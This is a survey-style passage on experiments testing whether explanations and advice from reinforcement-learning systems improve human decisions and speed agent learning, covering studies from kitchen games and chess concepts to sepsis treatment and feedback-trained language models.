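1. Name the decision that the explanation should improve and the person who makes it. For example, a supervisor has to decide whether to stop a delivery robot before it enters a wet square. The test should use new cases of that decision and people who resemble the supervisor.
2. Assign people at random to a real explanation, a placebo or no explanation. The placebo should look like the real explanation and be about as long. "The robot chose the route with the highest expected return" would do, because it is true of every route the robot chooses.
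3. Ask how likely each answer is to be correct, as a percentage, and compare the average with the share that were correct.

Suppose such a test gave these results:

| Group | Correct decisions | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Placebo | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Real explanation | 72% | 80% | 8 points |

The content of the explanation improved decisions by 12 percentage points. Confidence rose by 15 points, but text with no content accounted for 10 of them, which the researchers could not have known without the placebo group. They should also report accuracy among the most confident answers, because a supervisor who is wrongly certain that the robot is safe will not stop it.

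## Do explanations help people make better decisions in sequence?

People who understand a model better do not necessarily decide better. In a series of decisions, they also have to know what to do after each piece of advice. Three experiments improved people's results in games by giving them a short rule, worked examples or a shorter list of options. None of the three gave reasons for single recommendations. When intensive-care clinicians saw reasons for an AI's treatment advice, they became more confident but did not follow the advice noticeably more often.

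### One rule for a busy kitchen

Many jobs leave detailed records of what people did at each step. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, use such records to find the single rule that would help people most. They call this rule a tip, ρ, and it has the form

if ψ(s), then take action a

Here ψ(s) is a condition that is true or false in state s. Whenever it is false, people carry on as before. If π_H is a person's own policy, then π_H ⊕ ρ is that policy with the tip added, and the best tip is

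ρ* = the tip ρ with the highest J(π_H ⊕ ρ)

where J is the expected sum of rewards. A decision tree distilled from a network also describes what people already do right. A tip covers only one difference between people and the best policy, chosen because closing it should raise their reward most.

J is hard to calculate because a tip changes the states that people meet. The records contain little or no evidence about what people would do in the new states. The method therefore assumes that people will meet roughly the same states as before, and adds up the change in Q-value over the recorded ones:

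gain ≈ Σ [Q*(s, action with the tip) − Q*(s, action without it)]

Q* is the expected return if every later action is optimal.

The courier's choice between the neighbour and the office shows how this estimate can be wrong. The tip "go to the office" has an estimated gain of 10 − 5 = 5 points over leaving the parcel with the neighbour. But a courier who finds the right entrance only 30% of the time loses 1.3 points on average by following it. The estimate is too high for this courier because Q* is calculated as if the courier will then pick the right entrance.

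To test whether people could use such tips, the researchers built a game in which the player manages a kitchen and has to serve four burgers as fast as possible. Each burger needs chopping, cooking and plating, in that order, and the workers differ in how many time steps they need for each task.

| Worker | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
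| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Assigning tasks is difficult because a free worker may be bad at the only task available. If a burger is ready for cooking and only the server is free, the player can have the server cook it, which takes 12 steps, or leave the server idle until there is something to plate. Players see how long a worker needs for a task only after assigning it.

One version of the game had all three workers for three rounds. In the other, the chef left after two rounds, and players played four more with only the sous-chef and the server. The fewest possible steps were 20 with the chef and 34 without.

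The researchers first recorded 183 people playing one version and 172 playing the other, all without tips. A neural network learned a strong policy for the game, and the method searched for the tip that would most help the weakest quarter of players. It discarded tips that applied in fewer than 10% of the recorded states and tips that contradicted the network more than half the time. For comparison, the researchers took the tip that earlier players most often recommended and a tip from a simpler program that looked for the most frequent differences between players and the best policy.

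| Source of the tip | With the chef | Without the chef |
|---|---|---|
| New method | Chef should never plate | Server should cook twice |
| Earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | Server should cook once |
| Simpler program | Chef should chop once | Sous-chef should plate twice |

New players then saw one of these tips or none, including 1,317 in the version with the chef. In the last round, people with the new method's tip needed 22.5 steps on average, significantly fewer than any other group. Of these people, 35% achieved the best possible time, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

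The tip made a bigger difference among the 1,011 people who lost their chef. Those who saw the new method's tip needed 37.1 steps in the last round, and 19% of them achieved the best time, compared with less than 1% in every other group. People without a tip took until their fourth round to play as well as this group did in its first. The researchers recruited 1,400 people for each version, so more than a quarter are missing from the harder version's results. This could have affected the comparison if some tips made people more likely to give up.

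The simpler program's tip was part of the best policy, but it made players without a chef do worse than having no tip. The tip was about plating, which comes late in the game, and it didn't help with cooking, which was causing the delays. The earlier players' tip was wrong, since the server has to cook twice for the best time, but it still helped a little because it moved players closer to the best policy.

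### Following a tip and making it work

The tip "Server should cook twice" looked like bad advice to people who had just learned that the server was terrible at cooking. They followed it less often than others followed the earlier players' tip, but the share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021), an earlier version of the study, quotes comments in which some of them explained why. Several had ignored the tip at first because it seemed wrong, then tried it when they ran into trouble and did better. Others tried it, could not fit it into their play and gave up.

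People who saw this tip also learned things it did not mention. They more often had the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once, both part of the best policy. People who saw the tip about plating mostly learned only to follow it. A good tip therefore seems to lead people into situations where they can find the next good action for themselves. This is also a reason to doubt the method's assumption that tips do not substantially change the states people meet. Bastani and colleagues report that the assumption held in practice, but they also attribute the plating tip's failure partly to the new situations it led to.

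Persuading people to follow the tip did much less. In a follow-up with 1,496 people, some received money for following it in the first two rounds without the chef, some read that successful players had followed it, and some got both. Two rounds after these incentives ended, adherence to the tip was still higher than in a group that had only seen it, by 18% with money, 13% with both and 8% with the social message. But money improved the final time by only 0.4 steps, and the other two incentives made no significant difference. Introducing the tip gradually, a fourth approach, did not noticeably increase how many people followed it by the end. These results fit the theory of partial adherence, in which following more of the advice helps only if people can also carry out the rest of the plan.

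The tips came without reasons. Bastani and colleagues think a tip works if people understand it and why it is right, and their players had to work out why by experimenting. Experimenting takes little time in a game that lasts a few minutes. A reason such as "this leaves the sous-chef free to plate later" might have saved people a round or two, but the study did not compare tips with and without reasons.

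### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A tip can close a gap only if someone can state it as a short rule. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, may use ideas that chess players have no words for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas inside its network and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

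Like a probe, their method represents a concept by a list of weights, v, which it multiplies by the network's internal activity, z. But instead of naming a concept first, the researchers began with pairs of continuations from the same position, one that AlphaZero's search preferred and one that it rejected. They looked for weights that give the preferred continuation the higher score:

v · z(preferred) > v · z(rejected)

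They also kept as many weights as possible at zero, so that each concept depends on only a small part of the network's activity. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the published version of the study, describes this as a convex optimization problem, in which any solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall.

A list of weights that separates good continuations from bad ones may still be useless to a person, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that were teachable. For each concept, they collected positions in which it was especially strong and used them to train a weaker version of AlphaZero to choose the full program's moves. The concept passed if this training helped the weaker version on further positions with the same concept more than training on other positions did.

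The second filter was meant to select concepts that were new to people. The researchers compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games with its activity on games between people, trying to rebuild each concept's weights from the main patterns in each set. A concept passed if the patterns from AlphaZero's games rebuilt its weights more accurately. Passing shows that a concept is less typical of recorded human play than of AlphaZero's, but the concept may not be new to people, because a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears in games.

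The teaching used no words. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles taken from positions with the chosen concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles with the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first, though some improved much more than others.

Without a control group, it is hard to know why all four grandmasters improved. If the lesson had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve in one out of 16 such studies. The new puzzles may also have been slightly easier, or the players may have learned something more general, such as that the answer to an AlphaZero puzzle is often a move they would normally reject. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before solving the same new puzzles. The researchers made a comparison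 of this kind for the weaker program, but there are few grandmasters at this level to recruit.

The study also defined the correct answer as AlphaZero's move, so it measured whether the players got better at finding the program's moves, not whether they won more games. Its results from four players show that this kind of learning is possible, because top players had little left to gain from ordinary puzzles and still improved. They don't show how much the concepts contributed, or whether a club player would learn anything from the same positions.

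### A shorter list and no reasons

Straitouri and colleagues built a system that removes the actions an AI agent rates as poor and lets the person choose among the rest, without giving reasons or examples. They tested it in a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning square, while the other fires may spread to neighbouring squares. The player's score is the number of squares that never burn.

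The agent, a Deep Q-Network, gives every burning square a value, and the system rescales these values so that the best square gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A square a stays on the list if

q(s, a) + W ≥ 1 − ε

where q is the rescaled value, ε sets how much choice the player has, and W is a small random bonus. With ε = 1, every square is available and players are on their own. With ε = 0, the list usually contains only the agent's favourite.

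Suppose five squares are burning, with values of 1, 0.95, 0.88, 0.4 and 0. If ε is 0.1, a square needs a value of at least 0.9, so the player can choose between the first two. The third square joins them only when the bonus is at least 0.02, which happens about 5% of the time with the setting used in the study.

The random bonus makes ε easier to tune. As ε increases, the bonus makes a square appear on the list gradually more often. Without it, a tiny increase could add the square every time and change the results abruptly. Straitouri and colleagues prove that, with the bonus, the expected return changes smoothly with ε, at a bounded rate. Results at ε = 0.25 therefore give some information about ε = 0.24, so a search doesn't have to try every value.

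The search treats each value of ε as an arm of a bandit. It first splits the range of possible values in half, and people play a few games at the midpoint of each half, 0.25 and 0.75. It then drops any range whose midpoint did clearly worse than the best one and splits the remaining ranges in half, and people play more games at the new midpoints. This repeats until the planned number of games is used up. In the study itself, people played with a fixed set of values, and the researchers tested the search afterwards on the recorded results.

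The 1,600 participants played ten games each. With the best setting, the average reward was 29.65% higher than when people chose freely. Each square that catches fire counts as a loss in the reward, so roughly 30% fewer squares were lost. The agent alone also did far better than unaided people, but people with the short list beat the agent by 2.31%. The difference was statistically significant for values of ε between 0.08 and 0.12.

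The gain over the agent may be a slight overestimate, because the researchers picked the best of many settings using the same games they report. But several settings beat the agent, so the gain was probably not just luck. It would also help to know how well a program would do by choosing at random from the same lists, because if it did as well as people, their judgement would have added nothing.

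### Do users need to understand the model?

In the fire game, people did better than the agent without knowing when to rely on it and when to trust themselves, because the system decided how much choice to leave them. Players chose from a list of squares, which had several entries when the agent rated those squares almost equally and only one when it rated a single square far above the rest. Designers of decision aids have often assumed that people need to know when to rely on a model, and explanations are supposed to help them judge this.

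This is good evidence that people do not always need to understand the model to get good average results. But the system also took away players' ability to overrule the agent, which explanations are meant to support. A player who sees that the agent has made a mistake cannot choose a square that is missing from the list. In the game, the player only loses a few trees. But a courier who knows that the north entrance is closed, or a doctor who knows that a patient is allergic to a drug, needs to be able to refuse every option on the list.

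Straitouri and colleagues point out that a well-tuned system should do at least as well on average as the person or the agent alone, because the two extremes of ε correspond to those cases. This holds only while the situations resemble those used for tuning. If the fires began to spread differently, the same ε might exclude the best squares, and players would have no way to find out why. Someone still has to understand the model well enough to notice this, though it could be the developer rather than the player. The study also covers only one simple game, in which a wrong choice harmed nobody and the score measured exactly how well each person did.

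### Advice on treating sepsis

Doctors treating sepsis have no such score. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection, affects more than 1.7 million adults a year in the United States. Intensive-care clinicians treat it partly with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and they often disagree about how much of each to give. The effects of one dose influence the next decision, so the problem suits reinforcement learning.

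The best-known model for this task is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues developed. It divides patients' records into four-hour periods and sorts each into one of 750 states, based on measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. For each state, it chooses among 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluids with five levels of vasopressors. It learned from past patients which action was followed by the best chance of survival.

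Developers can't observe how a patient would have fared under a different treatment, so they estimate the policy's value from the records of patients whose doctors happened to treat them much as the model would have. If doctors agreed with the model half the time, independently in each of the 18 four-hour periods over three days, only about one patient in 262,000 would receive the model's choice of treatment throughout. The estimate can therefore depend heavily on a few unusual patients.

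Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) write in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* that this way of weighting patients may be one reason the model's recommendations often differ from what clinicians believe is right. They add that newer neural network models rely on the same kind of estimate. They still chose the AI Clinician for their study because it was the best known. They rebuilt it from the records of 18,143 patients and asked 24 clinicians to make decisions with its help.

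Each clinician treated four simulated cases based on real patients. They had no AI help on the first case and saw only the AI's recommendation on the second. The third case came with a chart of the five measurements that had contributed most to assigning the patient to a state. The fourth came with a chart of five possible treatments that showed the model's value for each and how often doctors had chosen it for similar patients.

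The explanations changed how clinicians felt about the AI. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than with the recommendation alone, and they rated its boost to their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time whichever version they saw, compared with 33% for clinicians who had not seen the recommendation. With 24 decisions for each version, the gap between 42% and 33% is about two decisions, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

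The study's design also limits the comparison. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so growing familiarity with the AI could explain some of the change in ratings. The researchers also deliberately chose cases in which the model's recommendations differed from common practice, so clinicians would probably agree with it more often on ordinary patients.

The clinicians' decisions matched the senior doctors' majority choice 63% of the time without the AI and 50% with it. This drop may not mean that the AI drew them away from usual practice, because the researchers worked out the majority choice from the decisions made without the AI, so those decisions were bound to match it fairly well. Nobody knows which treatment was best for these patients, so the study cannot show whether the AI made decisions better or worse.

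### Why the reasons did not persuade

The researchers asked the clinicians to think aloud and found four patterns of behaviour.

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did | Decisions the AI did not affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Relied on their own assessment | 21 of 21 |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts of the advice and changed or delayed others | 18 of 36 |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted the advice completely or not at all | 6 of 9 |
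| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time | 0 of 6 |

Negotiation was the most common pattern, but counting accepted and rejected recommendations would miss it. In 14 of their 36 decisions, the negotiators agreed with the AI about fluids or about vasopressors but not both. Others accepted a drug but wanted to wait an hour or two to see whether fluids were enough. This may be sensible, but the model's value for a treatment applies only if the doctor gives the whole combination now and follows the model's later choices. A doctor who gives only half of the combination has no estimate of that treatment's value. Sivaraman and colleagues note that the effects of such partial reliance are unknown.

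The chart of measurements showed why the model had put the patient in a particular group, but not why fluids or vasopressors would help that group. One clinician could not see why low blood urea should lead to fluids rather than vasopressors, and rejected the advice. Another had expected the model to use the pressure in a central vein, and spent extra effort guessing where the recommendation came from. Clinicians rated cases as harder when they saw explanations, and the difference was significant for the chart of alternative treatments.

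That chart persuaded some people, though not always for good reasons. One clinician took a higher score to mean that patients had done better with that treatment, and accepted it. The score is the model's own estimate, and it has all the problems of estimates made from old records. Another clinician gave up a plan to use vasopressors partly because few doctors had used them in similar cases. Some experienced clinicians objected to showing what other doctors had done because it could teach beginners those doctors' common mistakes.

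Other objections were to the model itself, so a better chart would not resolve them. The model's third level of fluids was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one clinician compared to sprinkling water on the patient. Guidelines suggest about 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight at the start, or 2,100 millilitres for a 70-kilogram patient. Four hours also seemed to clinicians too long to commit to a risky treatment. Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want to examine the patient further, for example by raising the legs to see whether more fluid would help, but the model had no access to such tests.

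Several clinicians said their trust would depend on rigorous evidence that the AI improved patients' outcomes. That is reasonable, because an explanation can help a doctor spot a recommendation that ignores an important fact, but it cannot show that following the model improves outcomes.

### Good advice now or better decisions later

An adviser that always recommends the best action may leave people no better at deciding without it. Suppose a courier earns 10 points a day by following the software's instructions, but only 5 on a day when the software is down. With another version, which gives hints and lets the courier choose, the courier earns 8 points a day at first and later 9 a day without the software. After 20 days with the software, the courier has earned 40 more points from instructions than from hints. If the software then goes down, the totals are equal after ten days, and hints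 give the higher total if it stays down for longer.

An adviser that is always available can still face this conflict. In Guan and colleagues' 2026 model of medical tests, the best policy varies its recommendations at first, which makes its early advice slightly worse but helps the doctor become better at interpreting the results.

The same reasoning applies to a short list of actions. A player who can never choose a low-rated square never sees the result of choosing one. The study could not show whether players in the fire game learned less because of this, since it measured how they did with the list and not after losing it. The method also tunes one ε to use in every situation. One could instead begin with a short list and lengthen it as the player improves, or occasionally offer a wider choice when a mistake would do little harm.

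Tips leave more room for learning, and the kitchen players discovered parts of the best policy that nobody had told them. But they could see the tip until the end, and every round without the chef was the same puzzle, so they may have learned to solve that puzzle rather than to manage a short-staffed kitchen. The grandmasters did face new positions, but their study had the control-group problem described above.

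Shymanski and colleagues tested people without help after practice, and those who had been given real reasons for pension advice did not clearly do better than those given none. But everyone had seen the right answers during practice, and people may learn much of what they need from answers alone. This would also explain how AlphaZero's solutions could teach grandmasters without commentary.

### How the researchers chose what to show

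The successful methods seem to have little in common. They differ from the sepsis charts mainly in how the researchers chose what to show people.

| Study | What people received | How the researchers chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | One rule | By the estimated gain for these players | Faster play than with other tips or none |
| Schut and colleagues | Solved chess positions | By whether a weaker program could learn from them and whether human games lacked the idea | All four players improved, with no control group |
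| Straitouri and colleagues | A shorter list of actions | By the results of people who used lists of different lengths | About 30% better than unaided players |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | A treatment with charts | To show how the model groups patients and rates treatments | More confidence in the AI, little change in decisions |

In the three games, the researchers based the help on what the person or another learner could do with it. The tip about plating was not chosen this way, and people played worse with it even though it correctly described the best policy. An explanation can therefore be faithful to a good policy and still not be useful, because the reader may be unable to act on the part it describes.

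The sepsis charts were chosen differently from the game tips, but that may not explain why they failed. In the games, the AI was clearly better than most people and every player got a score. Sepsis treatment has neither a clearly superior AI nor a score, and experienced clinicians have good reasons to resist a model that nobody has shown to help patients in practice. No study has yet given the same people, in the same task, both a tip chosen for its effect and an ordinary explanation of the model.

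A hospital could hardly tune a list of treatments by trying dozens of settings on hundreds of cases each, as researchers did in the fire game. Finding a tip looks more practical because it can use records of past decisions instead of new trials. But it also requires reliable values for each action, and critics of the AI Clinician dispute those values for sepsis.

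## Can explanations help an agent learn?

The tip in the kitchen game worked because it identified the decision that was slowing players down, which they couldn't tell from their finishing times alone. An agent that learns from rewards has a similar problem. If a delivery robot finishes a trip with a low total reward, it can't tell from that total which move was the mistake, or which feature of the scene should have kept it from making that move, so it has to compare many trips.

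This takes especially long when success is rare. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that estimating even one component of the update to a network's weights can take about 1/ε attempts, where ε is the success rate. For an agent that succeeds once in 100 attempts, that is about 100 attempts. At that success rate, a pass-or-fail result carries only about 0.08 bits of information, compared with one bit when success and failure are equally likely.

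Sometimes an agent cannot learn what to avoid from rewards alone, no matter how many trips it makes. For example, if every wet floor in training has a yellow sign and avoiding signs earns exactly as much reward as avoiding water, the agent cannot tell which of the two matters. An explanation could tell it, provided the agent has some way to learn from the explanation.

### Learning to predict explanations

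In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) placed agents in a room with four objects. One object was unique in one attribute, such as being the only green one, and the agent earned a reward for choosing it. The other attributes came in pairs, so the agent had to compare all four objects.

During training, a program wrote two kinds of explanation. One described the relevant properties of the object in front of the agent before it chose, and the other stated afterwards which features made the choice right or wrong. The agent learned to predict these explanations as an extra output and did not read them as input, so it needs none after training. Because the same internal activity feeds both the predictions and the moves, learning to predict "the only green object" also makes that fact available for choosing a move.

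Agents that learned this way solved the task more than 90% of the time, in both a flat grid and a three-dimensional room. Agents without explanations learned part of the task in the grid and performed close to chance in the room.

Another experiment recreated the problem of the water and the sign. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could use any of the three to identify it. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature. Agents trained with explanations that mentioned only one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, whichever it was. The rewards were the same in all these conditions, so the explanations alone determined which feature the agents learned to use.

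In the hardest task, the agents had to run experiments. Each episode had four rounds, and a single feature, such as shape, determined the reward in all of them. In the first three rounds, the agent could use a magic wand to change one object's colour, shape or texture, then pick an object and see whether it earned a point. The last round was worth ten points, and the agent could not use the wand. Agents trained without explanations did not learn this task, while agents trained with them often succeeded, even when they had to change one object to make a different one unique. The explanations named the relevant feature, but the agents only predicted them and never received them as input, so they still had to find the feature by experiment.

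### Explanations or just more information?

Predicting explanations gives an agent more training data than rewards alone, but Lampinen and colleagues found that the extra data did not fully explain the benefit. Explanations drawn at random from other rooms didn't help, so practice at producing sentences was not enough. Explanations that fitted the room but ignored what the agent had done helped much less than real ones, and not at all in the wand task. Reconstructing the whole image was no substitute, though an image contains far more information than a sentence. Giving agents the explanations as input didn't help, probably because a network can ignore an input more easily than something it has to predict.

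These comparisons show that the information has to concern the task and the agent's own behaviour, but not that it has to be an explanation in words. Lampinen and colleagues accept that predicting other signals that highlight the abstract features of a task might work as well. All their tasks were variations on one puzzle, and the program that wrote the explanations had access to the answer. Nobody could write such a program for a field that people do not understand well.

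### Turning explanations into rewards

An explanation can also determine when an agent gets an extra reward. In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) trained a model to match each move in a game to an explanation built from concepts, such as "blocks an opponent win" in Connect 4. Whenever the model found a matching concept, the agent received a small reward immediately instead of waiting for the end of the game. The researchers still had to set the size of each reward by trial and error.

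In Connect 4, the agent needed about 200,000 fewer training samples than an agent without these extra rewards to reach a similar win rate. In a lunar landing game, it learned about as fast as an agent with the game's usual expert-designed rewards. The agent receives only a number, so the wording of the explanation cannot have caused the gain. The wording instead lets a developer see why a move earned a reward.

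The same explanations can also help people learn. In two studies, with 75 and 105 participants, people played three games, watched an expert agent with or without explanations, and played three more. In Connect 4, concept-based explanations improved people's scores significantly more than no explanation, the name of the move, or its estimated value did. In lunar landing, people improved significantly only with concept-based explanations that left out less urgent reasons and merged repeated ones.

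However, the studies scored people by their average reward per move, using the same expert-designed rewards that the researchers used to train agents. A Connect 4 player who learned to occupy the centre would therefore score higher even without winning more games. The studies show that people learned the concepts, but they are weaker evidence that people played better.

### Advice that comes with its reasons

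Experienced agents can speed up a beginner's training by suggesting actions, but a suggestion without an explanation applies only to the state in which it was made. In *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Campbell and colleagues (2022) had the teacher explain each suggestion. They first used VIPER to turn the teacher's network into a decision tree. The teacher then sent each suggested action along with the path through the tree that led to it.

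For example, an experienced delivery robot might advise a new one to go up because the next square is wet and the dry route takes four moves. The new robot stores this rule and applies it in any building where both conditions hold. As it receives more advice, it combines the stored paths into its own copy of the tree. It follows the advice less often as training continues, so it can eventually outperform its teacher.

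The researchers compared this method with ordinary advice, using the same four rules for when the teacher should speak. Students given reasons reached the teacher's level considerably faster in Pacman and in a simulated rescue, where an engineer clears rubble so that a medic can treat victims. The benefit was slight in a football game. In the larger rescue task, these students needed about 6,000 episodes, compared with nearly 12,000 for a method that learns when to give advice. The size of this gap is uncertain because the researchers ran that method only once, as it required so much computation.

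Reasons also let a student reject advice. In another test, the teacher had trained in rooms without rubble, so it could not have taken rubble into account in its reasons. Its students therefore ignored its advice whenever they saw rubble. All four versions of the method reached the best possible reward within 10,000 episodes, while neither training from scratch nor retraining a copy of the teacher did so consistently. But this check detects only features that are missing from one of the two settings. If both robots had seen water and signs, and the teacher wrongly gave the sign as its reason, the student would accept the advice.

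### Finding the steps worth practising

An explanation can also help by showing where an agent should practise. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, look for the steps that contributed most to the outcome of a run. They train a second network to decide, at each step, whether to let the agent act normally (m = 0) or replace its action with a random one (m = 1). This network receives

R′ = R + αm

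where R is the ordinary reward and α is a small bonus for each random action. It therefore learns to allow random actions only where they do little harm.

The delivery robot's three actions on an empty pavement have Q-values of 8, 7.6 and 7.5, so a random action is worth 7.7 on average, 0.3 less than the best action. At a kerb with a van approaching, the Q-values are 7, 5 and −13, and a random action loses about 7.3. With a bonus of 0.5, the network would allow a random action on the pavement but not at the kerb, so it marks the kerb as a decisive step.

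RICE then continues the agent's training, starting some runs from decisive steps and the rest from the usual starting point. It also rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. To test whether the choice of steps mattered, the researchers also ran the method with randomly chosen steps.

| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | Restarts at decisive steps only | RICE with random steps | RICE |
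|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Hopping robot | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |

In driving, random steps produced only about a fifth of the improvement, so most of it came from finding the right steps. For the hopping robot, the improvement was small and random steps produced about 86% of it, so the explanation contributed little.

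An older method that practised only the decisive steps made the driving agent worse. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, in which an agent adapts too closely to a few situations. RICE needs a simulator that can restart mid-run and an agent that already reaches most of the useful states. Practising a decisive step may not help, because the agent may already take the best action there.

Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, passed key decisions from a trained agent on to new agents. The trained agent combined a neural network with a small memory for states that the network evaluated inaccurately. After training, the researchers listed the memories the agent had relied on most in a test run, with the action taken and the estimated value for each. A new agent used the listed action and value whenever it came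 close to one of these states.

In two grid worlds, new agents with the list solved the task in about 250 episodes. The researchers gave other agents a "shuffled explanation", an equally long random selection of the memories used in the test run. These agents did only slightly worse, and learned much faster than agents without a list. In a continuous task, where a car has to build momentum to climb a hill, agents with the random selection did much worse than agents with the real list. Much of the benefit in the small grids therefore came from receiving any of the expert's experience, while the choice of key decisions mattered more in the larger state space.

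### Explaining the question to the teacher

Some agents learn what to aim for by asking a person which of two actions or routes is better. An explanation can help the person give a more useful answer. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that carries a mug past a laptop and a person. The robot has already learned from demonstrations, but people cannot attend to everything while demonstrating, so it may know to avoid the laptop without knowing how far to stay from the person.

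The researchers changed the robot's starting belief and added an explanation. The "informed" belief kept what the demonstrations had taught about the laptop and discarded the unreliable estimate about the person, so the robot's questions targeted what it still needed to learn about the person. In the explanation, participants were told which feature the robot was unsure about and asked to focus on it.

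Twelve people tried all four combinations of belief and explanation, answering ten questions in each of two tasks. The informed belief and the explanation each significantly improved how well the robot recovered the intended goal (p < 0.001 for each). Together they helped more than expected from their separate effects (p = 0.002). The explanations also made questions easier to answer and reduced the workload. However, participants did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings showed no significant preference for explanations.

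The explanation changed what the person looked at. It also changed how the robot interpreted the person's answer, because the method assumes that people consider only the feature the explanation names. The study did not test these two effects separately. It also gave the robot a correct diagnosis of what it did not know, so the results don't show what happens when an explanation directs people to the wrong feature.

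Even a correct explanation can become harmful if the robot keeps using it. Suppose one route stays further from the person and the other stays further from the laptop. A teacher who considers only the person will choose the first, and the robot learns nothing about how to balance the two. The method also requires the squared weights to sum to at most 1, so if the weight for the person grows to 0.8, no other weight can exceed 0.6. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, explanations helped over the first few questions, but the results then declined. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the teacher's attention as the robot's uncertainty shrinks, but they have not tested this.

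### Training language models on written feedback

Language models often already receive written feedback, such as a user's complaint or a program's error message. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) use this feedback to create a training signal for every word of an answer. They show the model the feedback, see how its prediction of each next word changes, and train it to make the changed predictions without the feedback.

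Song and colleagues tested two methods. In self-distillation, the model answers, reads a critique and revises its answer, then learns to give the revised answer on the first attempt. In feedback modelling, it learns to predict the critique, much as Lampinen and colleagues' agents predicted explanations.

Self-distillation depends on how the method measures success. Suppose two of eight first answers are correct, and all eight are correct after revision. If training compares the revised answers only with each other, none stands out and the model learns nothing. Song and colleagues therefore use

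A = R(revised answer) − average R(first answers)

which gives each revised answer a positive signal of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and a much larger model wrote the critiques. The table shows the share of first answers that were correct, with no feedback at test time.

| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
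| Logic puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The gains were much larger for puzzles than for maths. Self-distillation did clearly worse when, as a control, the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct. A second attempt and a verdict therefore do not explain the whole benefit. But a stronger model wrote the critiques, which may have passed on some of its ability to solve the problems. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses this more directly, with comparisons that include a critique without the correct answer, the correct answer without a critique, and a general remark that the solution contains errors.

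Word-by-word feedback can also miss delayed consequences. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves this with a two-step problem. Methods like the one from Hübotter and colleagues correct each choice where it occurs but ignore how it changes the situations that follow. Such a method gets stuck there at an expected reward of 1/3, while one that accounts for the whole sequence reaches 2/5. Explaining the last step is therefore not enough if the mistake happened earlier.

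Deployed agents get fewer chances to learn, because a user who has commented on a report will rarely assess seven more versions of it. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits feedback to one score and one written comment per task. The agent then makes seven more attempts in a saved copy of the workspace. The original model uses the user's feedback and the first attempt to write a marking scheme, then scores the new attempts with it. The agent learns from these scores.

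With Gemma4-E4B, a small open model, this raised the average score on unseen AI research tasks from 21.3 to 41.2, compared with 37.0 for a method that learned only from the user's scores. On office tasks, the average rose from 40.2 to 46.8, compared with 44.5 for the scores-only method. Another model, given a hidden list of requirements, simulated the users, which probably made their comments more consistent than real users' comments.

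The extra attempts account for some of this gain. When the marking scheme came from the task description alone, the agent made just as many attempts but learned less. That version also left out the agent's first attempt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the user's comment.

### What wrong explanations cost

Scattered errors in explanations often do little harm to learning. The model in State2Explanation matched 13.9% of Connect 4 moves to the wrong explanation, yet the agent learned about as fast as with correct ones. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) uses written feedback to improve a model's instructions. The researchers reversed 20%, 40% or 60% of the outside evaluations behind the feedback, and the method became less able to improve the instructions at 60%. At that level, wrong evaluations outnumber right ones, so the average evaluation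 is wrong.

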